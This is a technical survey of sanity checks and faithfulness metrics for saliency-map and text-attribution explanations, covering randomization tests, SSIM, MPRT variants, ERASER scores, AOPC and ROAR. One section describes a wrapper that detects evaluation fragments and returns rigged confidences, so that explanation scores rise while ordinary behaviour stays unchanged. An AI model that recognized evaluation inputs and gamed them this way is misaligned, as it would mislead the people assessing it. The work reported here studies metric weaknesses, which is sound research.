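Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a method can describe a trained network and a random one correctly and still produce matching maps. An MNIST picture contains a digit on a blank background. A trained network uses the digit, so a correct map highlights it. A random network has nothing else to respond to, so a correct map may highlight the digit as well. Many ImageNet photographs also show a single object in the middle.

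Yona and Greenfeld describe this as confounding, which occurs when a third factor influences both a supposed cause and its effect. The supposed cause here is training, and the effect is a change in the map. The task influences both, because it determines what the trained network learns and which images the researcher makes maps of. Their remedy is to compare the maps separately for each task $t$ in which an image $x$ could occur, and to average the differences:

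$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(E(x; M_t) - E(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(T = t \mid X = x).$$

Here $M_t$ is the network trained on task $t$, $M'$ is the random network and $E$ gives the map. The original test corresponds to a sum over only ordinary tasks, such as naming the digit.

They then built tasks in which the correct maps should differ. In the simplest, the network had to distinguish ordinary digits from digits with the bottom part deleted, with half of the images of each kind. An intact digit can occur in both this task and ordinary digit recognition, so its sum includes both tasks. For ordinary digit recognition, training hardly changes the guided backpropagation map, as Adebayo and colleagues had found. But when the network was trained to detect the deletions, its map clearly differed from the random network's.

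Yona and Greenfeld added a rectangle, a hollow circle or nothing to MNIST digits, then trained one network to identify the added shape, if any, and another to identify the digit. Both reached 99% test accuracy. For the same image, guided backpropagation highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second. Neither map looked like the random network's.

The experiment on photographs used images that each combined two small ImageNet pictures. One picture came from a group of five classes that included espresso, the other from a group of five that included baboons, and the label was always the class from the espresso group. ResNet-18, a convolutional network already trained on ImageNet, reached about 77% accuracy after further training on these pairs. Its map for an image of an espresso and a baboon highlighted only the espresso. Maps for a ResNet-18 with random weights,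 and for the ImageNet version without the extra training, highlighted both pictures.

A second object removes the confounding because a trained network must rely on one object and ignore the other to solve the task, while a random network should not systematically favor either. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both pass this version of the test.

The evidence is limited to example maps from these two methods, judged by eye. Yona and Greenfeld also designed the tasks so that the early layers of a trained network would differ from those of a random one. Nie and colleagues found that guided backpropagation's maps depend on the early layers and hardly at all on the later ones, so the method could pass the test on these tasks without reflecting how the network reaches its final decision.

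When the test is used to reject methods, the objection means that an unchanged map on one task doesn't prove that a method ignores the network everywhere. The objection is less reassuring to someone debugging an ordinary classifier of single objects, who would still see much the same map if the network had learned nothing. The revised test is also easy to pass, because a method's maps need to change on only one task. An edge detector would still fail, but few methods are that bad. Yona and Greenfeld accept the principle behind the test and concede that it may be too weak a requirement to separate existing methods. They suggest comparing methods on constructed tasks instead.

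### A disagreement with occlusion tests

Another objection starts from a disagreement between the randomization test and the occlusion test, in which researchers cover the parts of an image that a map rates highest and measure how far the network's prediction falls. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) ran an occlusion test on three networks, blurring the 30 highest-rated patches in each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did much better than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. In the randomization test, guided backpropagation does worse than all three. At least four of the paper's six authors had helped to develop LRP, so they had a stake in the result, though readers can check their mathematics.

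Part of their explanation concerns what remains when a researcher randomizes only the upper layers. The network can then be written as

$$f(x) = g(\phi(x), \theta_R),$$

where $\phi$ is the lower part, which keeps its trained weights, and $g$ is the upper part with random weights $\theta_R$. If $\phi$ doesn't respond to a pixel, nothing in $g$ can recover it, whatever its weights. A faithful map should give that pixel a score near zero both before and after randomization, which makes the two maps similar. Binder and colleagues randomized the upper layers of VGG-16 five times and compared LRP maps. Areas such as a lake surface and grass stayed unimportant, while a fish's outline and the features of a face stayed important.

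Large activations also tend to keep their influence. Suppose one group of $n_L$ activations is at least $K$ times as large as another group of $n_S$, and random weights with mean zero combine them in the next layer. The probability that the large group contributes a positive total, and the small group contributes at least as much, is no greater than

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(K\sqrt{\frac{n_L}{n_S}}\right).$$

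For groups of equal size, this bound is 25% when $K = 1$ and about 6% when $K = 5$. Parts of the image that strongly activate the last trained layer will therefore probably dominate the output of the random layers too. For methods such as gradient times input, they will also dominate the map.

The skip connections in a ResNet preserve even more, because they carry an activation around a layer and add it to the layer's output. If we treat the layers above as approximately linear, the class score splits into $A(x; \theta_R) + B(x)$, and randomizing the layer changes only $A$. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of ResNet-34, the scores of the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with their original values, and the LRP map barely changed. Since the prediction had also barely changed, a faithful map should have stayed much the same, even though this looks like a failure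 in the randomization test.

These arguments show that a faithful map can stay somewhat similar after randomization. But they apply only while trained layers or skip connections preserve something, so they don't justify every unchanged map. In the bone X-ray example from Adebayo and colleagues, the guided backpropagation map looked practically the same even though the entire network was random.

### Why noisy maps score well

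The rest of the explanation concerns the structural similarity index (SSIM). For two matching windows $A$ and $B$ of a pair of maps, SSIM multiplies a term for average brightness by

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C},$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances within the windows, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C$ is a small constant. Suppose both variances are 1, the covariance is 0.5 and $C$ is 0.01. The term is then 1.01/2.01, or about 0.50. Adding independent noise with variance 1 to each map raises the variances to 2 and leaves the covariance at 0.5, so the term falls to 1.01/4.01, or about 0.25. The method now appears far more sensitive to the weights, although the noise tells nobody anything about the network.

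Binder and colleagues prove that, among maps with fixed averages and non-negative covariance, SSIM is lowest when the covariance is zero. A map of random numbers, which explains nothing, therefore passes the randomization test with almost the best possible score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so the plain gradient may do well partly for this reason. Gradient times input contains this noise too, and methods that average gradients contain less of it.

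However, the occlusion test can favor some methods over others. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that covering patches produces partly implausible images and that different ways of covering them give different results. Blurring may pose a more specific problem because it removes edges and texture. A map that traces edges will pick out the patches that blurring damages most, so guided backpropagation could do well for reasons that have little to do with how the network chose a class.

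Even so, the noise argument is enough to undermine a ranking by SSIM, because the score doesn't separate change caused by the weights from change caused by noise. Binder and colleagues recommend using the similarity score only to decide whether randomization affected the map at all. The test can still be used this way to reject a method whose map doesn't change. They also suggest measuring change only at pixels to which the trained layers respond, or removing the part of the explanation that comes through skip connections, but they warn that such fixes are hard to define formally or would have to be tailored to each architecture.

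### Absolute values, black pixels and scaling

How the maps are processed before they are compared can reverse the test's result. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) showed this in *A Note About* for integrated gradients, a method they had introduced with a colleague. They were responding to an early workshop paper by Adebayo and colleagues, which had found that trained and random networks produced similar maps.

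As in the ten-pixel example, shared zeros at black pixels inflate the Spearman correlation of absolute values. If a share $p$ of the pixels is zero in both maps and the other scores are unrelated, the correlation in a large image is about

$$\rho = \frac{3p}{3p + (1-p)^2}.$$

This gives 0.86 when half of the pixels are zero and 0.98 when 80% are zero. Roughly 80% of the pixels in an MNIST picture are black. Sundararajan and Taly found the same effect by simulation.

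They then recalculated the correlation for 50 MNIST images using only the non-black pixels. It dropped to about 0.4 as soon as they randomized the output layer. Multiplying an image by each of two unrelated lists of random numbers gives two results with an average correlation of 0.42, so 0.4 is about what you would expect when the gradients have nothing in common. When they kept the signs, the correlation over all pixels fell to zero.

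The usual pictures hide these changes. Sundararajan and Taly showed positive and negative scores separately and saw parts of a handwritten 8 switch from counting for the class to counting against it as they randomized the network. The sum of the scores also shrank toward zero, but a viewer can't see this if the software rescales every map to full brightness.

The longer paper by Adebayo and colleagues came out four months later and also reported signed correlations. The objection shows that absolute rank correlation is not a sound reason to reject a method, but it doesn't weaken the case against guided backpropagation. Sundararajan and Taly acknowledge that it also doesn't show integrated gradients is trustworthy. They agree that what people infer from the pictures needs further work, and the objection doesn't settle that question.

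Scaling raises a similar difficulty. Suppose one pixel in a map scores 100 and the rest score between 0 and 1. Stretching the map to run from 0 to 1 squeezes all the other pixels into the bottom hundredth of the range, so their differences almost disappear. Binder and colleagues instead divide each score $e_i$ by the map's root mean square,

$$\frac{e_i}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_j e_j^2}},$$

where $d$ is the number of pixels. A single extreme pixel still affects this, but much less.

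Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, also trace the similarity of such maps to multiplication by the input. They ran the tests on text classifiers too and found that conclusions about images don't carry over directly, so a method's failure on images is not a reason to reject it for text.

### Two repaired tests

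Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the Model Parameter Randomisation Test (MPRT) with two versions, Smooth MPRT and Efficient MPRT. Their paper, *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, extends an earlier workshop paper, *Sanity Checks Revisited*.

They first checked whether the order in which layers are randomized matters. Accuracy on ImageNet fell to chance, about 0.1%, as soon as they randomized one layer at either the top or the bottom of VGG-16 or ResNet-18. But the maps changed faster when they started at the bottom. Guided backpropagation and a version of LRP, which had seemed almost unaffected in the top-down test, became noticeably more sensitive. This supports Binder and colleagues' argument about what the lower layers preserve. The ranking of the methods changed only slightly, however, so the order explains little of the disagreement between tests.

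Smooth MPRT aims to stop noisy methods from gaining an advantage:

1. Average the trained network's maps over 50 noisy copies of an image, as SmoothGrad does.
2. Randomize the network from the lowest layer upward, and compute a new averaged map in the same way at each stage.
3. Compare each new average with the original average using SSIM.

As expected from the noise argument, SmoothGrad and the absolute gradient then looked less sensitive to the weights, while guided backpropagation hardly changed. But the largest SSIM gap between methods shrank only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Either noise causes only a small part of the gap, or the averaging leaves much of the noise in place.

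Smooth MPRT needs at least 50 times as many maps, and it makes it harder to distinguish SmoothGrad from the methods it builds on. Hedström and colleagues also concede that noise is arguably a real property of a method. A user who looks at a single gradient map sees the noise, so removing it before scoring may make the method look better than it is.

Efficient MPRT avoids comparing the two maps pixel by pixel:

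1. Compute the map $e$ for the trained network, sort its pixel scores into 100 bins and calculate the entropy $\xi(e) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of pixels in bin $i$.
2. Randomize the entire network and calculate the entropy of its map $\hat{e}$.
3. Report the relative rise, $\big(\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)\big)/\xi(e)$.

Entropy is low when most scores fall into a few bins and high when they spread evenly. Hedström and colleagues reason that a random network's output is more disordered, so a faithful map should become more disordered too. For example, a trained network's map might have 70% of its scores in one of four bins and 10% in each of the others, which gives an entropy of 0.94. If the random network's map has 25% in each bin, its entropy is 1.39 and the score is 0.47. A positive score is good, and zero means no change in complexity.

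A method no longer scores well just because its maps are noisy, since a map of random numbers has about the same entropy for the trained network as for the random one. The score needs only two maps per image and doesn't depend on the order of the layers. But entropy doesn't depend on where the pixels are. If a map highlights a bird's beak for the trained network and an equally large patch of sky for the random one, the two maps have the same histogram. The method then scores zero, even though its map has changed completely and the original test would detect the change.

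Hedström and colleagues applied Efficient MPRT to ten attribution methods and a control that produced random maps. The rankings differed greatly from those of the original test, and guided backpropagation moved above the gradient and SmoothGrad. No method was best on every network and dataset. The random control scored lower than in the original test, but in some settings it still beat GradCAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP by small margins, which makes the rankings in those settings hard to defend.

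Three versions of the model parameter randomization test (MPRT) were compared for reliability on a scale from 0 to 1. A reliable test's scores should stay stable when the input or the network is slightly disturbed and change when the disturbance is severe. Across 16 combinations of datasets, networks and methods, Efficient MPRT averaged 0.65, Smooth MPRT 0.62 and the original 0.61. The original was never the best of the three, but many of the differences were within the variation between runs. A test can be reliable in this sense without measuring faithfulness.

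The repaired tests don't yield an agreed ranking, and they don't rule out any method. When Hedström and colleagues randomized the networks, the outputs of all ten methods changed to some degree, so all ten pass if any change is enough. Even guided backpropagation passes, which shows how much rejecting a method depends on the amount of change required.

### Object detectors

Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) ran into this threshold problem in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*. An object detector draws a box around each object in a picture and names the object, so a saliency map can explain either the name or the position of the box. The researchers tested guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and the SmoothGrad versions of both on three detectors, using 15 photographs for the model test.

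Besides SSIM, they used a checklist of visible features that gave each method up to 7 points. A method lost points if its map for the random network looked like an edge detector's output or contained artifacts, and gained points if the map's texture or range of scores changed.

| Detector | Guided backpropagation, with and without SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients, with and without SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
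| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD512 | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the test result depends more on the detector than on the saliency method. For guided backpropagation, this is because the method differs from the plain gradient only at ReLUs. EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, so guided backpropagation's perfect score on that detector is the plain gradient's score.

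SSIM can also mislead in the opposite direction from noise, by staying high when a map has changed. After randomization, Faster R-CNN's guided backpropagation maps contained a checkerboard pattern whose center moved over the image, but SSIM remained high because the checkerboards looked so similar. Without a threshold fixed in advance, the same maps can count as a pass or a failure. The paper's captions describe Faster R-CNN as failing the test, while the text counts all the explanation methods as passing because their maps did change.

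### Vetoes and rankings in current use

Researchers who propose a new method often run the test on it and treat failure as disqualifying. *Deep Integrated Explanations* (2023) applies both the model and the label tests to a new attribution method. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (2020) extends the test to explanations that justify a prediction by pointing to similar training examples. This version ranks the training examples by their relevance to a test input, once for a trained network and once for a random one. If the two rankings are almost the same, the relevance measure fails a minimal requirement. The objections about black pixels and SSIM do not apply to this version.

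Even when most correlations from a randomization test look clear, one can need interpretation before it counts against a method. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) reports twelve correlations for a new method, covering top-down, bottom-up and single-layer randomization. Eleven lie between −0.18 and 0.30, and the paper treats the results as a pass. The twelfth, from randomizing one layer alone, is 0.92. That would be a failure if the network's output changed a great deal, but correct if the output hardly changed, so interpreting the correlation requires measuring the change in output too.

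The objections apply more strongly to rankings. *Finding the right XAI method* (2023), a guide for climate scientists, scores each method by averaging the correlation between the original and randomized maps over all layers. This average can favor a noisy method or penalize a faithful one because of what the trained layers preserve. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) scores explanations of satellite and aerial image classifiers with Efficient MPRT, which avoids both problems but ignores where the highlights fall. *REPEAT* (2024) uses Efficient MPRT because the original test takes so much computation, and applies it to estimates of how uncertain the importance scores are. The systematic review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) lists the original test as one of many fidelity metrics, usable for any kind of explanation that has a suitable similarity measure.

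Layer-by-layer randomization is especially hard to interpret in transformers, the architecture of most language models and many newer image classifiers. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, write a standard vision transformer block as

$$x'_l = x_l + \text{MHA}(x_l), \qquad x_{l+1} = x'_l + \text{MLP}(x'_l),$$

where MHA and MLP are the block's two trained parts. Both steps add something to the existing activation, so a block with random weights still passes on what it received, and Binder and colleagues' argument about ResNets should apply throughout the network. Randomizing every block avoids most of this difficulty, but it no longer shows which layers a map depends on.

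Jeanneret and colleagues built a modified transformer whose class score is a sum of contributions from separate image patches. These contributions also form the saliency map. They evaluated the maps by inserting or deleting patches in order of importance and tracking the class probability. This method tests the trained network itself, as Binder and colleagues prefer, but it requires showing the network incomplete images.

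*Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) describes a tool for reading a model's neurons and requires nine checks before anyone uses it on a new model. Two of the checks test whether the readings differ from what the arithmetic or the sampling alone would produce, and failing either one rules out the tool for that model. Neither of these two checks randomizes the model's weights. The other seven measure how much the readings depend on factors such as the number and length of the prompts. Researchers must report those results and respect the limits they imply, but a poor result does not disqualify the tool.

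## Raising comprehensiveness and sufficiency without changing the explanation

Binder and colleagues ran occlusion tests on photographs. In the equivalent tests for text, researchers delete words and measure how much the model's confidence changes. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are two widely used scores based on such tests. Hsia and colleagues raised these scores, in one case to the maximum, without changing the explanations. Their method works because texts with missing words are easy to tell apart from ordinary ones. This difference also distorts the scores when nobody is trying to raise them.

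### The ERASER benchmark

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) defined comprehensiveness and sufficiency for a benchmark of the same name. The benchmark contains seven English datasets, with tasks such as judging film reviews, checking claims against sources and working out what a clinical trial found. Human annotators marked the passages that support each correct answer, so researchers can test how plausible a model's explanation is by comparing it with those passages. The two scores are meant to measure faithfulness.

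Let $f(x)$ be the probability that a model gives to its predicted class for the full text $x$. Let $e$ be the tokens in the explanation and $x \setminus e$ the text that remains without them. With the class held fixed, the original definitions are

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus e), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(e).$$

High comprehensiveness means the model loses confidence without the highlighted words. Low sufficiency means the highlighted words alone preserve its confidence. Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign of sufficiency, making it $f(e) - f(x)$, so that higher is better for both scores. Sufficiency below refers to this reversed version unless stated otherwise.

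A saliency map scores every token, so evaluators have to choose how many tokens count as the explanation. DeYoung and colleagues either used the average number of tokens that annotators marked in that dataset, or averaged the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. On film reviews, the averaged comprehensiveness was 0.187 for LIME, 0.142 for the gradient, 0.129 for attention weights and 0.058 for random highlights. LIME deletes parts of the input many times and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions. Attention weights are the numbers a language model uses to combine information from different tokens.

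DeYoung and colleagues call how to measure faithfulness an open question, and they released the test data publicly partly because they did not consider the choice of metrics settled.

### The limits on the two scores

Suppose the model's confidence on the full text is $c$. Confidence on a fragment can be anything from 0 to 1, so comprehensiveness lies between $c - 1$ and $c$, and sufficiency lies between $-c$ and $1 - c$. Adding them gives

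$$\big(f(e) - c\big) + \big(c - f(x \setminus e)\big) = f(e) - f(x \setminus e),$$

which cannot exceed 1. It equals 1 only if the model is certain when it sees the explanation alone and gives the class no probability when it sees the rest.

Higher model confidence raises the maximum possible comprehensiveness and lowers the maximum possible sufficiency. With two classes, $c$ is at least 0.5, so sufficiency cannot exceed 0.5. Because $c$ cancels when the two scores are added, the sum depends only on how the model responds to fragments, not on its confidence in the full text.

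In the film-review example from the first section, the model is 0.7 confident that "I like this movie. The acting is great." is positive. Suppose the explanation is "like" and "great", and the model's confidence falls to 0.4 without them. Comprehensiveness is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. If someone alters the model so that its confidence without those words is 0, comprehensiveness rises to 0.7 − 0 = 0.7, the maximum for this review, even though the explanation is still the same two words.

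Sufficiency can be raised in the same way. If the model is 0.6 confident when it sees only "like great", sufficiency is −0.1. Raising that confidence to 1 raises sufficiency to 0.3, and comprehensiveness and sufficiency now sum to 1.

### How the wrapper works

Hsia and colleagues automated this alteration with a wrapper, a program that encloses an existing model and saliency method and intercepts every input. It contains a detector, which is a second language model trained to recognize what kind of text has arrived. The wrapper then behaves in one of three ways:

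1. If the input is an ordinary text, the wrapper passes it to the original model and returns that model's output.
2. If the input consists of the explanation tokens for class $y$, the wrapper returns a confidence of 1 for $y$ and 0 for every other class.
3. If the input is what remains after removing the explanation for class $y$, the wrapper returns 0 for $y$ and 1 for some other class chosen at random.

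The wrapper receives only the fragment, so the detector has to identify both the kind of fragment and the class whose confidence should be changed. With $|\mathcal{Y}|$ classes there are $2|\mathcal{Y}| + 1$ cases. For film reviews there are five: an ordinary review, the explanation for "positive" or "negative", and the remainder after removing either explanation. Hsia and colleagues trained the detector on every training text, its explanation and its remainder, and labeled the fragments with the predicted class. Each combination of model and saliency method needed its own detector.

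A perfect detector would give every text a comprehensiveness of $c$ and a sufficiency of $1 - c$, the highest possible values. Predictions on ordinary texts would still come from the original model, and the saliency method would still be explaining that model, so neither the predictions nor the explanations would change. The highlights might change if someone instead ran a method like LIME on the wrapped system, because LIME itself feeds the model texts with missing words and the detector could respond to those too.

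### How far the scores rose

Hsia and colleagues used BERT, a language model from 2018, for both the predictions and the detector, and took the top 10% of tokens as the explanation. These are their results for film reviews:

| Explanation | Comprehensiveness, original | Comprehensiveness, wrapped | Sufficiency, original | Sufficiency, wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | −0.11 | −0.09 |
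| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Random highlights | 0.01 | 0.65 | −0.06 | 0.12 |

The model's F1 score, a measure of how well it classifies, was 92.4 before and after wrapping. On the original model, comprehensiveness ranked the explanations sensibly, with random highlights near zero and LIME at 0.38. After wrapping, random highlights scored 0.65. A reader comparing that score with LIME's 0.38 would prefer the random highlights, even though they were generated without looking at the model.

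Sufficiency rose much less than comprehensiveness because the original model was already 85.8% confident on average when it saw only the explanation. It was also 77.7% confident when it saw only the remainder, which left comprehensiveness much more room to rise. The negative values after wrapping must come from detector errors, since a perfect detector can't produce them. Detector accuracy on film reviews was between 85.0% and 93.7%.

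On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, the wrapper raised comprehensiveness from 0.03 to 0.73 for integrated gradients and from 0.09 to 0.73 for LIME. For LIME, the detector was 99.8% accurate, and comprehensiveness and sufficiency summed to 1.00. The published figures for random highlights on BoolQ are unreliable because they repeat the film-review figures exactly and conflict with the paper's appendix. On MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, the claim that predictions stay the same is only approximately true, since the F1 score fell by up to 1.1 points, presumably because the detector mistook some ordinary texts for fragments.

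### Off-distribution inputs without an adversary

The wrapper works because training on ordinary reviews does little to determine how a model responds to fragments such as "I this movie. The acting is." Two models can give the same answers on every ordinary review and opposite answers on fragments. The scores can therefore be manipulated, and even in a model without the wrapper they may depend on chance details of training.

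Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the effect can be for images. A ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant color. A new network trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so the remaining pixels still contained most of the information needed for classification, and the original network failed mainly because it had never seen such pictures.

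This doesn't obviously make the scores wrong. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) point out in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that, for a given trained model, replacing part of the input undoubtedly caused the drop in confidence. Asking how the model would have responded if the remaining fragments had been familiar means asking about a different model with different training.

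Hase and colleagues object that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, while its response to unfamiliar fragments may instead reflect its initial weights or the random seed of the training run. They imagine a BERT model that learns to classify single words as positive or negative. The researcher "deletes" a word by replacing it with a placeholder token that never occurred in the training data. Suppose the model gives "great" a confidence of 0.95. If it happens to give the placeholder 0.90, comprehensiveness is 0.05 and the word seems unimportant, but if it happens to give the placeholder 0.10, comprehensiveness is 0.85. Nothing the model learned about words determines which of these occurs.

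How researchers delete words also matters. Hase and colleagues deleted the same randomly chosen tokens in five ways and compared the accuracy of standard models on the resulting inputs. On SST-2, a sentiment dataset, replacing tokens with a list of zeros lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than replacing them with a placeholder. Both versions removed the same words, so the difference comes from the replacement.

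### Whether comparisons on one model survive

A defender of the scores can reply that the wrapped model is a different model, and Schuff and colleagues' example of a replaced system illustrated that faithfulness can change with the model. The wrapped model does lose its confidence when the highlighted words are removed, so its high comprehensiveness may be correct and the experiment may show no dissociation.

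This reply fails for random highlights. The detector for these highlights learned from random selections of words, so a different random tenth of the review would have triggered it equally well. The wrapped model's confidence falls because words are missing, not because those words were important. On an ordinary review, its prediction still comes from the original model, which the random highlights do not describe.

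The reply is more convincing in a narrower form. If a researcher compares several explanation methods on one model that nobody has altered, then no method benefits from a wrapper, and the ranking might still be sound. Experiments by Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, seem to support this. They study versions of the scores that remove all $N$ tokens of a text one after another and average the loss of confidence:

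$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(f(x) - f(x \text{ without the first } i \text{ tokens in the ranking})\big).$$

AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve". Removing the most important tokens first gives comprehensiveness, where higher is better, and removing the least important first gives sufficiency in its original sense, where lower is better.

Perfect explanations of two models can receive different scores. Take two linear models with four inputs, all equal to 1, so that each weight is exactly what its input contributes:

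| | Weights | Comprehensiveness of the true ranking | Sufficiency of the true ranking (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Model B | 0.0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.35 |

For model A, removing the inputs in order of importance lowers the output by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. Model B's output falls by 0.7 at the first step because the model relies mostly on one input. Model B's explanation scores better, although both explanations are exactly right.

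Interactions between inputs have a similar effect. When either of two words is enough for a model's prediction, removing the first doesn't lower the output, but when both are required, removing the first causes the full drop. Edin and colleagues built one small model of each kind. The highest possible comprehensiveness was 0.6 for the model that needs either word and 0.925 for the one that needs both.

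The same problem appeared in real language models. For short Yelp reviews, the highest possible score was around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues therefore find the lowest and highest possible scores, $L$ and $U$, for each model and input, and report $(\text{AOPC} - L)/(U - L)$. Checking every order of removal is feasible only for very short texts, so for longer ones they use a search that keeps only the most promising orders.

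Edin and colleagues tested eight attribution methods on twelve language models and five datasets. Normalization often changed which models appeared to have the most faithful explanations, but it mostly preserved the ranking of methods within one model. On longer Yelp reviews, the rank correlation between original and normalized sufficiency was 0.47 when ranking models and 0.97 when ranking methods. They conclude that researchers don't need to normalize when comparing methods on a single model, though their tests don't rule out exceptions.

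However, this stability is partly built into the calculation. For one model and one text, every method has the same $L$ and $U$, so normalization can change the order of the methods only when scores are averaged over texts. Suppose $L$ is 0 for two texts, while $U$ is 0.2 for one and 1 for the other. Method P scores 0.2 and 0.5, and method Q scores 0.1 and 0.65. Q has the higher raw average, 0.375 against 0.35. After normalization P leads, with 0.75 against 0.575. Such reversals were uncommon in the experiments, but that doesn't show that the ranking reflects faithfulness. If deletion misrepresents what matters to the model, the normalized score contains the same error.

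### One image classifier, several rankings

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, tested the scores on one fixed network, the situation the narrower defence relies on. The network classified CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, with 86% accuracy. To compare four saliency methods and an edge detector, they removed up to 100 of each image's 1,024 pixels by replacing each one with either the dataset's average color or a random color.

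When they removed the highest-rated pixels first, as in comprehensiveness, gradient times input ranked best if they replaced the pixels with the average color. If they used random colors, SHAP, which divides a model's output among its inputs, ranked best. When they removed the lowest-rated pixels first, as in sufficiency, the ranking roughly reversed. The edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition, a method related to LRP, did best, and gradient times input did worst.

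The edge detector ignores the network, so its success must come from the images and the removal procedure. It gives low scores to large areas of even color. When the lowest-scored pixels are removed first, painting those areas with an average color removes little that helps identify the object, so the network stays confident. When the highest-scored pixels are removed first, painting every pixel of an edge in one color leaves a line that the network can still use. Tomsett and colleagues found that random colors destroy edges more effectively and raise the edge detector's score in this second order.

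The rankings also varied from image to image. Tomsett and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if the methods have the same ranking on every image and about 0 if the rankings are random. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest alpha for any score was 0.48, and it dropped to 0.37 without the edge detector. Average scores are therefore a poor guide to which method is best for a particular image, which is what someone checking a single decision needs to know.

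For SHAP, results from the two orders of removal had a correlation of 0.77 across images. Because high values are good in one order and bad in the other, SHAP mostly looked good by one standard on the same images where it looked bad by the other. This is likely because the model loses confidence easily on some images, whichever pixels are removed.

These results come from one small network, and Tomsett and colleagues present them as evidence that such scores can be unreliable, not that they always are. Still, the results show that holding the model fixed does not guarantee a trustworthy ranking.

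Hase and colleagues found another weakness in comparisons on fixed text classifiers. Their random search generates many random explanations, scores each one and keeps the best. When both methods used about 1,000 passes through the model, random search beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons, by up to 21.5 points on a 100-point scale. This would be a good way to find explanations if the score were faithfulness itself, but if the score is only a proxy, random search shows that it can be optimized directly, without a wrapper. LIME's lead in the original ERASER results may have a similar cause, because LIME also deletes parts of the input and records how the model's output changes.

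People also use the scores to compare different models, and a sound ranking of methods on one model would not cover that use. ERASER was built to compare systems with different models. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading venues that compare AOPC scores across models, including some that train models to be easier to explain. A training method that changes how a model responds to fragments can raise the model's scores just as the wrapper does, even if no one intends to cheat.

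### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed to make the damaged inputs familiar by training new networks on them. Their method, called ROAR (remove and retrain), works as follows:

1. Compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-rated share of each image's pixels, such as 10% or 50%, with an average color.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
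4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A lower accuracy counts in favor of the saliency method.

They first tried this on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which contained information about the label. The worst possible ranking removes the 12 useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even under this ranking, which made the ranking look fairly good. With retraining, accuracy correctly stayed the same until all 12 useless features, 75% of the total, were gone and the useful ones began to be removed.

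On three large sets of photographs, the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random rankings. Only VarGrad and a squared version of SmoothGrad, which both combine many noisy gradient maps, clearly beat random. The plain gradient had passed Adebayo and colleagues' randomization tests, so a map can depend strongly on a network's weights and still fail to locate useful pixels by this measure.

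But ROAR evaluates the maps with networks other than the one they explain. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very probably informative to the original network too. The inference is weaker when accuracy does not drop. If a faithful map of the wolf-and-husky classifier leads to the removal of the snow, a new network can learn to recognize the animals' faces instead. Accuracy then stays high, and the faithful map scores poorly. *GANMEX* (2020) accordingly describes ROAR as more an indicator of whether a method finds the dataset's key features, whereas AOPC measures the particular model.

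Removing pixels can also add information. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that a retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as cues. For example, if a map covers a bird exactly, removing the pixels it covers leaves a bird-shaped hole.

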